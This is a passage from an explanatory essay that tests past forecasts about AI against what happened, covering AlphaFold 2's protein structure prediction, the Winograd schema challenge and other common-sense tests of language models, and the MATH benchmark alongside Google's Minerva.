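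Most of the pessimistic opinions now quoted are recollections. *AI revolutions in biology* says that most researchers had not expected a solution in their lifetimes. Venki Ramakrishnan, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the structure of the ribosome, said in November 2020 that the advance had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted. Both accounts of what researchers believed may well be right, but people who have just been surprised don't reliably remember what they expected. Neither account gives a year or names a missing idea, so they are hard to score as forecasts.

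AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 contest by a wide margin. DeepMind reported a median GDT of 92.4 for all targets and 87.0 for the hardest category, which roughly meets AlQuraishi's standard two years early. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. On 3,144 newer proteins without a close relative in the training data, the median error was 1.46 ångströms.

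### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 searches databases of more than two billion sequences for relatives of each new protein and lines them up in a table with one row per sequence and one column per position in the chain. It can also use the known structures of a few relatives as templates. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy drops substantially with fewer than about 30 related sequences, and that having more than about 100 adds little.

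The program keeps a second table that represents how each pair of positions is placed relative to each other. A stack of 48 network blocks called the *Evoformer* repeatedly updates both tables using attention, the transformer's central step. Each block combines the columns of the sequence table to find positions that vary together and adds the result to the pair table. The pair table in turn influences which positions the next block compares in the sequences, so an estimate of the shape can change how the network uses the evolutionary evidence.

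The Evoformer was also designed so that the network could easily learn to keep the distances between amino acids consistent. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart. The programmers made each pair's entry depend on the other two sides of every triangle it belongs to, but they did not write the rule itself into the network.

The *structure module* then builds the protein. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point facing the same way, and the module moves and turns them over several rounds. At this stage neighbouring pieces don't have to stay joined, so the module can correct one part of the protein without moving the rest. It uses a form of attention that gives the same results however the whole protein is rotated, so the network doesn't have to learn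 what a protein looks like from every angle.

In a step called *recycling*, the program feeds its answer back into the network and repeats the process three times. Easy proteins reach their final shape in the first few blocks of the first pass. For ORF8, a difficult protein from the COVID-19 virus, the network kept rearranging the structure until nearly the end.

Jumper and colleagues trained a network on experimental structures and used it to predict the shapes of about 350,000 other proteins. They kept the most confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch, with 75% of its examples drawn from those predictions and 25% from experiments. They often gave the new network only part of a protein or a sample of related proteins, which made the first network's predictions harder to reproduce and trained the new one to work from less evidence.

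The team also tested versions with parts removed and found that, as with AlphaGo, many parts contributed. Networks with only one of the two triangle operations still produced highly accurate structures, though using both was better. The design reached high accuracy without training on its own predictions, although this training improved accuracy considerably. Recycling improved accuracy markedly and added little training time. A final adjustment using conventional physics removed impossible bond angles and collisions but did not improve accuracy.

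### Ideas, computing and data

AlphaFold 2 is a good example of progress through ideas, because it used little computing for a major AI system of 2020. One model took about 11 days to train on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. At the chips' maximum speed, that would be about 7 × 10²¹ operations, a fortieth of GPT-3's training compute. The real figure must be lower, because no program runs chips at maximum speed the whole time. DeepMind trained five such models for the contest, using at most an eighth of GPT-3's training compute in total.

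More experimental data cannot explain the jump either. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 only on structures released by 30 April 2018, just before that year's contest began. Its rivals in 2020 could use the same public archive, and several used the same large sequence database, but the best of them had about three times AlphaFold 2's error. AlQuraishi was right that waiting for more structures would not help.

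The compute for the final training run leaves out the failed experiments. AlQuraishi thought the first AlphaFold's ideas were simple but would probably have gone undiscovered without the staff and computers to try many designs quickly. He credited about half of its improvement to those ideas and half to engineering. The AlphaFold 2 paper has 34 authors, and much of their computing probably went into designs they abandoned.

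AlphaFold 2 also depended on decades of laboratory work. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971, held structures for around 100,000 different proteins, many of which had taken months or years to determine. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, credits these experiments as well as the new machine learning methods. Cheap DNA sequencing mattered too. Jumper and colleagues reran the contest with one or both of two databases removed, each rich in DNA from soil, seawater and other environments. Removing either one lowered the average score by less than one GDT point, but removing both lowered it by 6.1, and the scores for a few proteins fell by more than 20. Even if a biologist had thought of the Evoformer in 1990, there would have been too few structures and sequences, and computers would have been far too slow.

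### Could a simpler design have worked?

Later programs have dropped many of AlphaFold 2's specialized components. ESMFold, which Meta released in 2022, does not look up related sequences. It uses a language model that was trained to fill in missing amino acids in millions of proteins and, in doing so, learned some of the evolutionary patterns that related sequences reveal. DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 (2024), which also handles DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules, does much less processing of related sequences. It replaces the structure module with a diffusion model, which starts with randomly scattered atoms and gradually moves them into place, without AlphaFold 2's built-in treatment of rotation.

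Apple went further with *SimpleFold* (2025), which describes a model made of general-purpose transformer blocks, with no triangle operations, that learns protein geometry from examples. The model's largest version has three billion parameters and is competitive on standard tests, although it trails AlphaFold 2 on the 2020 contest's proteins. Larger versions performed better, as larger language models do.

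| Program | Evolutionary evidence | Triangle operations | Builds the structure with | Predicted structures used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Related sequences | Yes | Special geometric module | Up to 350,000 of its own |
| ESMFold | Protein language model | Yes | AlphaFold 2's module | About 12 million from AlphaFold 2 |
| AlphaFold 3 | Related sequences, used less | Yes | Diffusion model | Many from earlier AlphaFold versions |
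| SimpleFold | Protein language model | No | Standard transformer | About 9 million, many from AlphaFold 2 |

AlphaFold 3 is good evidence that the structure module was dispensable, since DeepMind replaced it and the results improved. The evidence that the triangle operations were dispensable is much weaker. Only SimpleFold does without them, and it learned from millions of structures predicted by a program that used them. It trained on roughly nine million predicted structures, about 90 times the number of different proteins whose structures experimenters had determined in five decades. Nobody could have supplied those predictions in 2018, and no affordable laboratory programme could have made up the difference. SimpleFold may therefore show only that a plain network can imitate a specialised one once the specialised one exists. Training the same model on experimental structures alone would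 be a fairer test of whether the specialised design was necessary.

*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested general-purpose AI by having 12 coding agents predict structures from the 2024 contest without help from other neural networks. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT of 56.9 when it could search sequence and structure databases and 24.1 when it could not. With the databases, the agents nearly matched AlphaFold 3 on proteins with a close relative of known structure, but scored less than half as high as it did when a search found no such relative.

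Even these results may depend partly on specialised data. For *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (2026), Tu gave models the beginnings of 668 obscure microbial proteins and asked for the next amino acid. Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on the real sequences and 9% of the time on shuffled ones. GPT and Gemini models did hardly better on the real sequences than on the shuffled ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 models can design proteins that bind to a chosen target, and 35 of 322 small designs did so in laboratory tests. But oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports that they are weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. So far, scaling up general models has not replaced specialised model design.

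AlphaFold 2 probably counts as a conceptual breakthrough when measured against AlQuraishi's 2018 forecast, and it is a stronger candidate than AlphaGo. Attention, evolutionary evidence and programs that go directly from sequence to structure had all been published by 2018, but the Evoformer's triangle operations and its constant exchange between the two tables had not. Nobody has shown that an older design could have done as well with the data available. Steady improvement might still have produced the same result a few years later, since academic groups were still advancing and AlQuraishi himself expected further gains from combining Xu's distances with a rival group's better folding software.

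If AlQuraishi was right that the field needed new ideas, it got them in less than two years. In estimating four years, he assumed that progress would continue at its recent pace, and he saw the need for a breakthrough as a reason to doubt that it would. The breakthrough instead made progress faster than that pace.

### What remains unsolved

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape, which is only part of what biologists mean by the folding problem. *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era*, a 2025 review, divides the problem into three parts, following the biophysicist Ken Dill: the forces that make one shape stable, how a chain reaches that shape so quickly, and the prediction of the shape from the sequence. AlphaFold 2 did not resolve Levinthal's paradox, which concerns the second part. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* concluded in 2021 that DeepMind had solved the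 basic prediction problem for most proteins that fold, but not the questions of how they fold or how they move and change shape as they work.

Prediction itself is also incomplete. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls the folds of single domains (compact units within a protein) nearly solved, since at least one 2024 entrant got each fold right. Groups of proteins that fit together are harder. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found more than 30% of these targets highly challenging, especially antibodies attached to the molecules they recognise, and each team got only about a quarter of the challenging ones right. CASP saw signs of a plateau in 2024 and set up its 2026 contest to "catalyze breakthroughs" on immune complexes, drug-like molecules, RNA and proteins with several shapes. According to Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*,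 one of the most successful teams that year used a program that runs several existing prediction engines and picks the best result. The team took first place in several categories, including immune complexes, though a ranking does not measure how close the predictions came to the real structures.

AlQuraishi's standard for a solution was a GDT score for a protein's overall shape, which did not cover folding pathways or protein motion. He warned separately that fine detail was further off and that a high score might not be enough for practical biology. AlphaFold 2 met his standard and also got much of the fine detail right. It is less clear what the researchers who expected no solution in their lifetimes meant by one. They were wrong by decades if they meant predicting a protein's final shape, but they may still be right if they meant a physical explanation of how the chain finds that shape.

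## Language understanding and common sense

In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that computers would not translate as well as people in the foreseeable future, because good translation requires knowledge that no dictionary contains. The field took notice because he had been one of the first full-time researchers in machine translation. His paper, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), based the argument on one sentence from a children's story. After a boy called Little John finds his lost toy box, the story continues, "The box was in the pen."

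Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. A translator has to know this too, since most languages have different words for the two kinds of pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer make the right choice. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start machine translation research, had thought that a program could settle the meaning of any word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers. The story never mentions the relative sizes of toy boxes and pens, so reading more of it would not help a machine.

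Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He called that "utterly chimerical", because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia. A person who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, ten, eleven and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had seriously proposed a way for a machine to do the same.

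Bar-Hillel (1962) made the claim more carefully. He wrote that machine translation had reached an impasse and was unlikely to get out of it without "a radical change in the whole approach". Unlike "no imaginable program", this wording allows for success by some other method. He did not expect the new method to be statistical. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, the 1960 report to which he attached his demonstration, has a section criticising colleagues who overestimated statistics.

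### The Winograd schema challenge

Fifty years later the computer scientist Hector Levesque turned the same difficulty into a test. He named it after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar pair of sentences in his 1972 thesis. In 2012 Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, gave this example:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

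"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. A *Winograd schema* is a pair like this, in which changing a word or two changes what the pronoun refers to. The program sees only one sentence of each pair, chosen at random, and must say what the pronoun refers to. A simple rule such as "pick the noun that comes first" is right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so it scores 50% on average. This pair requires nearly the same knowledge as Bar-Hillel's story, namely which things fit inside which.

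Levesque and his co-authors wanted the test to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistic from a large collection of text would reveal the answers. They rejected a sentence in which a racecar overtakes a school bus because it is going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together, and replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They expected statistics to fail on the remaining pairs because words like "give" and "receive" appear in much the same contexts, yet swapping them reverses the answer. In Winograd's own pair, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" either feared or advocated violence. Levesque and his co-authors thought it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of the two verbs could determine whom "they" refers to.

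They thought the approach most likely to succeed was to write down common-sense knowledge in a formal language and program a computer to reason with it. But if statistical methods worked better, they wrote, "so be it". They did not predict when a program would pass the test, saying only that it was far beyond the state of the art.

### From 58% to 90%

The only contest took place in July 2016. Six programs entered, and the first round had 60 slightly easier pronoun problems, without the paired sentences. According to the contest's web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the best program got 58%, so nobody won a prize and the second round never happened. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that most entrants had built the knowledge needed for the published examples into their programs, which did no better than chance on new ones.

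Their history of the challenge also shows that the favoured approach reasoned reasonably well but got stuck because nobody could supply all the background knowledge it needed. One reasoning program solved 84% of the schemas when a person supplied that knowledge and translated each sentence into logic by hand, but fewer than half when software did that part.

Language models took the test in a different way. A programmer replaces the pronoun with each candidate, giving "because the trophy is too big" and "because the suitcase is too big", and checks which version the model rates as more probable. These are scores on the standard set of 273 sentences:

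| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules that look up relevant knowledge | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Recurrent language model (an older design than the transformer) | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, with no training on schemas | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, trained further on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, trained further on similar schemas | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no training on schemas | 88.3% |

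People scored about 92% on a sample of the same schemas. BERT and RoBERTa are both transformers, and RoBERTa is essentially BERT trained for longer on more text. The jump of nearly 18 points in six months therefore came from more data, including WinoGrande, a new set of about 40,000 practice schemas written by paid internet workers. Its creators filtered part of the set to make shortcuts harder and used that part as a tougher test. By 2021 a larger transformer scored 91.3% on that test, compared with 94% for people.

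### What the test's creators concluded

Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, two of the three people who proposed the challenge, helped write the paper that declared it defeated. Its lead author, Vid Kocijan, had built the system that scored 72.5%. They concluded that the challenge had been easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but had failed as a measure of common sense. They also wrote that the assumption behind the challenge was mistaken, because a machine does not need common-sense knowledge and the ability to reason with it to work out what a pronoun means.

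Several colleagues had warned them about the challenge. Hofstadter wrote to Davis in February 2011 that it would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Ed Hovy, another researcher, said a smart graduate student would probably crack it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built his system. Hofstadter was right that systems would pass the test without settling what understanding is. He was less right about the method, because he expected engineers to find tricks for one narrow kind of sentence. GPT-3 scored 88% without any practice on schemas, and it could also write essays and answer trivia questions.

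In 37 of the 273 sentences, simple word associations do point to the right noun. For example, a roof is more often "repaired" than a fallen tree is. But these sentences cannot account for much of the final score, because even if RoBERTa got all 37 right by word association alone, it must still have solved about 89% of the others.

In a 2021 study that Kocijan's team discuss at length, Yanai Elazar and colleagues cast more doubt on the apparent progress. They attributed it to lax scoring, leftover clues in the sentences, and knowledge that had leaked in from huge training sets. When they corrected for these, the models' scores dropped significantly. Kocijan and his co-authors add that the study covered models trained on labelled examples, not systems such as GPT-3 that learned only from raw text.

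### Hofstadter on Google Translate

By January 2018 Google Translate was using neural networks, and some journalists thought that human translators might soon be out of work. Hofstadter (2018), in *The Shallowness of Google Translate*, tested it and was relieved. He gave it a remark about a couple who own two of everything, including his car and her car. French possessives agree with the thing owned rather than the owner, so the program's translation, "sa voiture et sa voiture", didn't show whose car was whose. Hofstadter's own version made this clear by adding "à elle" and "à lui". When the program translated his version back into English, both cars became "his own car". It also missed that a German sentence was about women scholars, and turned a supervisor of graduate students in a Chinese memoir into a graduate student.

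When a friend asked whether a database a million or a billion times larger would fix this, Hofstadter thought it would not. He argued that the program related words only to other words and lacked ideas. He thought machines would translate admirably only once they were as full of ideas, emotions and experiences as people are, which was "still extremely far away". He did not think it impossible, since he regards the brain as a machine.

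*Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018), a blog post published a few days later, accepted many of Hofstadter's criticisms of Google Translate but not his conclusion. It questioned why excellent translations should require human experience when the program already produced mediocre ones without it. The post's argument has held up better, since language models became far more capable over the next five years without any human experience of their own.

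Hofstadter publicly changed his mind about how capable AI systems could become, and how soon. In a podcast interview in mid-2023, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he now feared AI would soon eclipse humanity, which he had always thought possible in principle but very distant. He was still critical of some of what the models wrote, and that same summer he published a scathing response to an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice.

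Translation is harder to score. Current models translate Hofstadter's towels example correctly, but he printed the correct French in his essay, so they may have seen it. How close machines come to a good professional still depends on the language and the text. Hofstadter also said he would admit defeat only if a machine wrote an artistic novel in rhyming English verse, which is a much stricter test than competent translation.

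### The octopus

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more general argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They distinguish *form*, the marks or sounds of a language, from *meaning*, the link between those forms and what speakers intend to convey about something outside language. A system that learns only by predicting text has access only to form, so they concluded that it cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

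Their thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it becomes good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult for coconuts and asks for B's opinion, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without being found out. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't give a useful answer because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

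The two authors tried the bear question on GPT-2 in December 2019. One of its five answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and got seven, six, ten, five and a piece of unrelated dialogue. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

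That last claim failed almost immediately. In May 2020, before Bender and Koller presented their paper, OpenAI published results for GPT-3, which it had trained only to predict text. GPT-3 had over 200 times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 in the bear test. Given a few worked examples, it got all of OpenAI's two-digit additions right, and about 80% of the three-digit ones. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found only 17, so GPT-3 cannot have memorized most of the answers.

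The broader argument is harder to refute, partly because Bender and Koller define meaning as a link to the world outside language. A model that has only ever processed text lacks that link, whatever it writes. But they also predicted that such a model would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", because people constantly say new things and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. Bar-Hillel's chairs raise the same difficulty, and he had already identified the way round it, which is that a system doesn't need to store an answer it can work out.

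Bender and Koller limited their claim carefully. They allowed that a model might learn some meaning from photographs or from examples that people had labelled, and a little from the tests programmers write alongside computer code. They also said that accurate translation by a system trained only on separate texts in each language could be a counterexample. Their claim covers GPT-3's arithmetic. Today's chatbots give usable advice about bears, but they fall outside the claim because developers train them on human ratings and often on images as well as text.

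### The object on the table

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave an even simpler example in 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, and that even a hugely powerful text model, "your GPT-5000", would never learn it. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that within months GPT-3.5 could answer the question of what happens to the object fairly consistently, and that GPT-4 could do so easily.

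GPT-3.5 is the better counterexample, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 on images too. LeCun's remark is also unlikely to have leaked into the models' training text, since almost all of that text dated from 2021 or earlier, before he made it.

To support his claim, LeCun argued in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Yann LeCun*, that babies learn how objects behave mostly by watching them, and that this background knowledge may be the basis of common sense. He may be right about babies, but a model can evidently infer the rule about tables from text. Even if no book states the rule, plenty of books mention trays of drinks, loaded carts and furniture on moving ships. LeCun still thinks that language models are the wrong route to superhuman intelligence, as he argued in the podcast's 2024 interview, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, but the table example no longer supports that view.

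### What did the work

Neural networks acquired encyclopedic knowledge by learning to predict text, without anyone having to compile it. In the Fridman interview, LeCun gives the example "the cat is chasing the blank in the kitchen". The network scores every word in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 as a candidate for the blank, and training raises the score of the correct word. Over billions of sentences, the network predicts better if its parameters capture what makes some words likelier than others, including facts about cats, kitchens and suitcases.

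Predicting text is an old idea. By 1951, Claude Shannon was measuring how well people could guess the next letter of an English passage. The transformer let developers apply the idea to far more text, with far more computing power. 80,000 Hours judges that the biggest cause of progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was applying far more computing power to the same techniques, though better methods also contributed (a later section covers how much).

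Instruction training came last. A model trained only to continue text often responds to a question with more text of the same sort, and GPT-2 mostly responded to the bear story by continuing it. Developers therefore have people rate a model's answers for usefulness, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. This made the models much easier to use and test, but GPT-3 had already done well on Winograd schemas and sums without it.

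The forecasts differ in how many of these ideas were still to come:

| Forecast | What it doubted or ruled out | What happened | Key ideas published after the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | A program choosing the right "pen" | Language models do it easily | Practical training of many-layered networks; attention; the transformer |
| Levesque and colleagues, 2012 | Statistics alone solving the schemas | 90% in 2019 | Attention; the transformer |
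| Hofstadter, 2018 | Good translation from more data, without experience | Large improvement, hard to score | Instruction training for language models |
| Bender and Koller, 2020 | A pure language model adding three and five | GPT-3, the same year | None needed |
| LeCun, 2022 | A text model learning that objects move with the table | GPT-3.5, within months | None needed |

Bar-Hillel's 1962 claim holds up best. The field did need a radical change of approach, and no affordable amount of computing would have made the dictionaries and grammar rules of his day work. He was also right about the foreseeable future, since machine translation stayed poor for decades. But he was wrong to treat the encyclopedia as unimaginable just because he could not see how anyone would write it.

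The forecast by Levesque and his colleagues is harder to judge. The transformer appeared five years after their 2012 forecast, and it counts as a new idea. Whether it was necessary is less clear, because a recurrent network had already reached 64% in 2018 with far less training than the later systems, and nobody has shown how well that design would have done with as much training as GPT-3. They were wrong about which research programme would succeed.

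By January 2018 the transformer had been public for seven months, although Google Translate had not yet switched to it. The last three forecasts therefore came after the main idea had been published. Most of the later work was scaling, and these forecasters underestimated how much it would achieve.

### Is passing the tests enough?

A critic can accept every score above and still deny that the programs understand anything. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) compares Winograd's sentences to the Turing test and says that programs could exploit weaknesses in both without human-level intelligence. Bender and Koller cite two examples from 2019. BERT did surprisingly well on a test about the logic of arguments, but its score fell to chance when researchers added versions of the questions with one part negated. It also did significantly worse than chance on a set of sentence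 pairs designed to defeat shortcuts based on shared words.

Tu's 2026 protein test of Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that specialised training data can still make far better models seem more capable than they are. Outsiders rarely know what data a developer has used, so a high score on any published test of common sense is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, the Winograd schema about the trophy and the suitcase has appeared in hundreds of articles, which may be in a model's training data.

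But leaks cannot explain all of AI's successes. In its October 2026 update, 80,000 Hours points out that AI has now solved hundreds of important mathematical problems, many of which had been open for decades. No training set contained those answers. These results rule out the idea that language models can only repeat what they have read, but they don't show that the same systems have reliable common sense about toy boxes. A machine could well be brilliant at mathematics and still have patchy common sense.

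As with McCarthy and chess, a forecast about a named test fails once a machine passes it, even if the test turns out to measure less than everyone hoped. Bar-Hillel chose the sentence about the pen as his test, and LeCun chose the table. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern wrote that anything that answered their questions correctly would very probably be "engaging in behaviour that we would say shows thinking in people". They deliberately avoided the question of whether it was really thinking.

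In 2022, Kocijan's team proposed harder tests, in which a machine would read a long document and answer open questions about it in its own words, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Hardly any common-sense benchmark allowed free answers at the time. People now routinely use language models for both kinds of task, and 80,000 Hours reports that the length of the programming and security tasks that AI can complete is doubling about every four months. Progress is less certain on long, loosely defined work whose results are hard to check, and the complaint about common sense still has some force there.

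## Competition mathematics

The best-known forecast about competition mathematics was based on a calculation, whereas Bar-Hillel, Hofstadter, and Bender and Koller argued from examples and thought experiments. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) tested language models of several sizes, extrapolated the trend, and concluded that bigger models would not be enough.

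The MATH benchmark has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, including 5,000 for testing. In one, the task is to count the different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red one, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones. Each problem has a single final answer (seven, in this case), so a program can mark it. To gauge the difficulty roughly, the benchmark's creators gave 20 problems to each of six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got eight right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

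The models did much worse:

| Model | Parameters | Preparation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | Extra training on mathematics | 5.4% |
| GPT-2 | 0.3 billion | Extra training on mathematics | 6.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.7 billion | Extra training on mathematics | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | Extra training on mathematics | 6.9% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | Eight examples in the prompt | 3.0% |
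| GPT-3 | 175 billion | Eight examples in the prompt | 5.2% |

The paper's figure of roughly 10³⁵ parameters follows if accuracy rises by the same number of points with each tenfold increase in model size. The largest GPT-2 has 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, which is about 1.18 tenfold increases, and it scored 1.5 points higher, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. Reaching 40%, the score of the student who disliked mathematics, would take another 33 points, or about 26 more tenfold increases from the largest GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 had fewer than 2 × 10¹¹ parameters.

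Hendrycks and colleagues called it impractical to rely on bigger models for strong results on MATH. They wrote that if the scaling trend continued, researchers would have to discover "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs" before models could do well on the benchmark. This is an unusually clear claim that breakthroughs were necessary. They gave no date, but they said that bigger versions of existing models would not solve MATH in the foreseeable future.

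### Problems with the trend line

The four GPT-2 models span little more than one order of magnitude in parameter count, and the estimate extends their trend across 26 more. The rise in accuracy from 5.4% to 6.9% amounts to about 75 extra correct answers out of 5,000. With so little data, small differences change the estimate greatly. The same calculation gives about 10²⁹ parameters from only the two smallest models, and about 10⁴² from the 0.3 billion and 1.5 billion models.

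All of these numbers are far out of reach, so measuring the slope more carefully wouldn't have changed the conclusion. The bigger error was assuming that the slope would stay the same. Suppose a problem takes eight steps and a mistake in any of them spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will solve about 6% of such problems, rising to 17% at 80% per step and 43% at 90%. A model can therefore improve steadily at the steps while its score barely moves, until the score suddenly starts to climb. Scores had also risen quickly from a low start before. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication.

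The researchers also tested the largest model under worse conditions. OpenAI did not let outsiders train the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 any further, so they could only show it eight sample problems with answers. The prompt had no room for worked solutions, and GPT-3 had to answer straight away.

Large models do much better at mathematics when they write out their steps. But when Hendrycks and colleagues had the largest GPT-2 do this, its accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that an early mistake led to errors in everything the model wrote after it, and added that writing out steps might help once models became more reliable.

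The prediction came true within a year. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked solutions in the prompt so that a model would imitate them and write out its own reasoning before answering. Small models produced fluent but illogical solutions and did worse than when they answered immediately. The largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The content of the steps seems to have mattered, because scores barely improved when the models printed a row of dots instead of reasoning, or gave their reasoning only after answering.

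*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports that writing out steps starts to help models at about 10²³ operations of training compute, or roughly 100 billion parameters. In the MATH paper, GPT-2 was far too small to benefit, and GPT-3, the only model large enough, had to answer without writing out steps.

### Minerva

On 30 June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a language model that scored 50.3% on MATH. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, 2022) started with PaLM, whose largest version had about three times as many parameters as GPT-3. They trained it further on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers and mathematical web pages (Google Research, *Minerva*), keeping the formulas, which ordinary text cleaning often destroys. Their prompt contained four worked solutions, so Minerva wrote out its steps. Minerva attempted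 each problem dozens or hundreds of times, and the researchers took the most common final answer.

That last technique is called *majority voting*. It works because wrong attempts tend to produce many different answers, while correct attempts agree. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 30% of its attempts and gives no particular wrong answer in more than 10%. A single attempt will probably fail, but in 64 attempts the right answer should come up about 19 times and the most common wrong one about six times, so the vote will nearly always be correct.

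The paper gives MATH scores for three sizes of model:

| Parameters | PaLM | With mathematical text | With mathematical text and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The models wrote out their steps in every case, so the table cannot show how much the steps contributed.

Adding parameters alone raised PaLM's score by only about four points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, PaLM would have needed more than 10¹⁹ parameters to reach 40%, which is far fewer than 10³⁵ but still an impossible number.

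Training on mathematical text helped much more. The smallest model with this training beat the largest without it. Increasing model size tenfold also helped more than before, adding about 11 points. If that trend continued, a model with about two trillion parameters would reach 40% without voting. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the largest model trained on only 26 billion tokens of the new text, compared with 109 billion for the mid-sized model. The largest model's extra training took about a quarter of GPT-3's training compute, by the usual estimate.

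Voting then added between 11 and 17 points. With it, the middle model passed 40% with about a third as many parameters as GPT-3.

The MATH paper's results already strongly suggested that training on more mathematical text could raise scores. The paper introduced a 23-gigabyte set of exercises, mostly computer-generated. A GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4% after training on them, while a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 whose extra training used only MATH's own problems scored 5.2%. The paper described the exercises as worth about as much as a 130-fold increase in parameters. But its estimate of 10³⁵ parameters varied only the size of the model, not the training text.

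Minerva does not seem to have memorised the answers. Lewkowycz and colleagues took the 100 problems that the mid-sized model solved most consistently across attempts, searched the mathematical web pages for them, and found none. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems, which did not clearly lower the model's accuracy. From a sample of its solutions, they estimated that about 8% of its correct answers came from faulty reasoning.

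### What forecasters expected

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the MATH paper, commissioned forecasts of the benchmark from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by 30 June 2022, 21% a year later, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt thought the predicted progress was surprisingly fast. The experts he talked to also underestimated progress (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*).

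Google announced Minerva on the day the first forecast came due. Its score of 50.3% was about four times the forecast for 2022 and almost matched the one for 2025. If Google had waited one more day, the best published score would still have been 6.9%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. When progress comes in jumps this large, a forecast for a single date can be badly wrong in either direction, so the later scores are a better test of the forecasts. By June 2023 the record was 69.6%, more than three times what the forecasters had expected two years earlier.

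Better-paid forecasters were surprised too. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the score for 2026. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would be higher than Minerva's 2022 result.

The contest also covered MMLU, a multiple-choice test with questions from high-school to professional level. The forecast for June 2022 was 57.1%, and the best result was 67.5%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% the following year. Progress was slower than forecast on only one of the contest's four benchmarks, the one for adversarial images.

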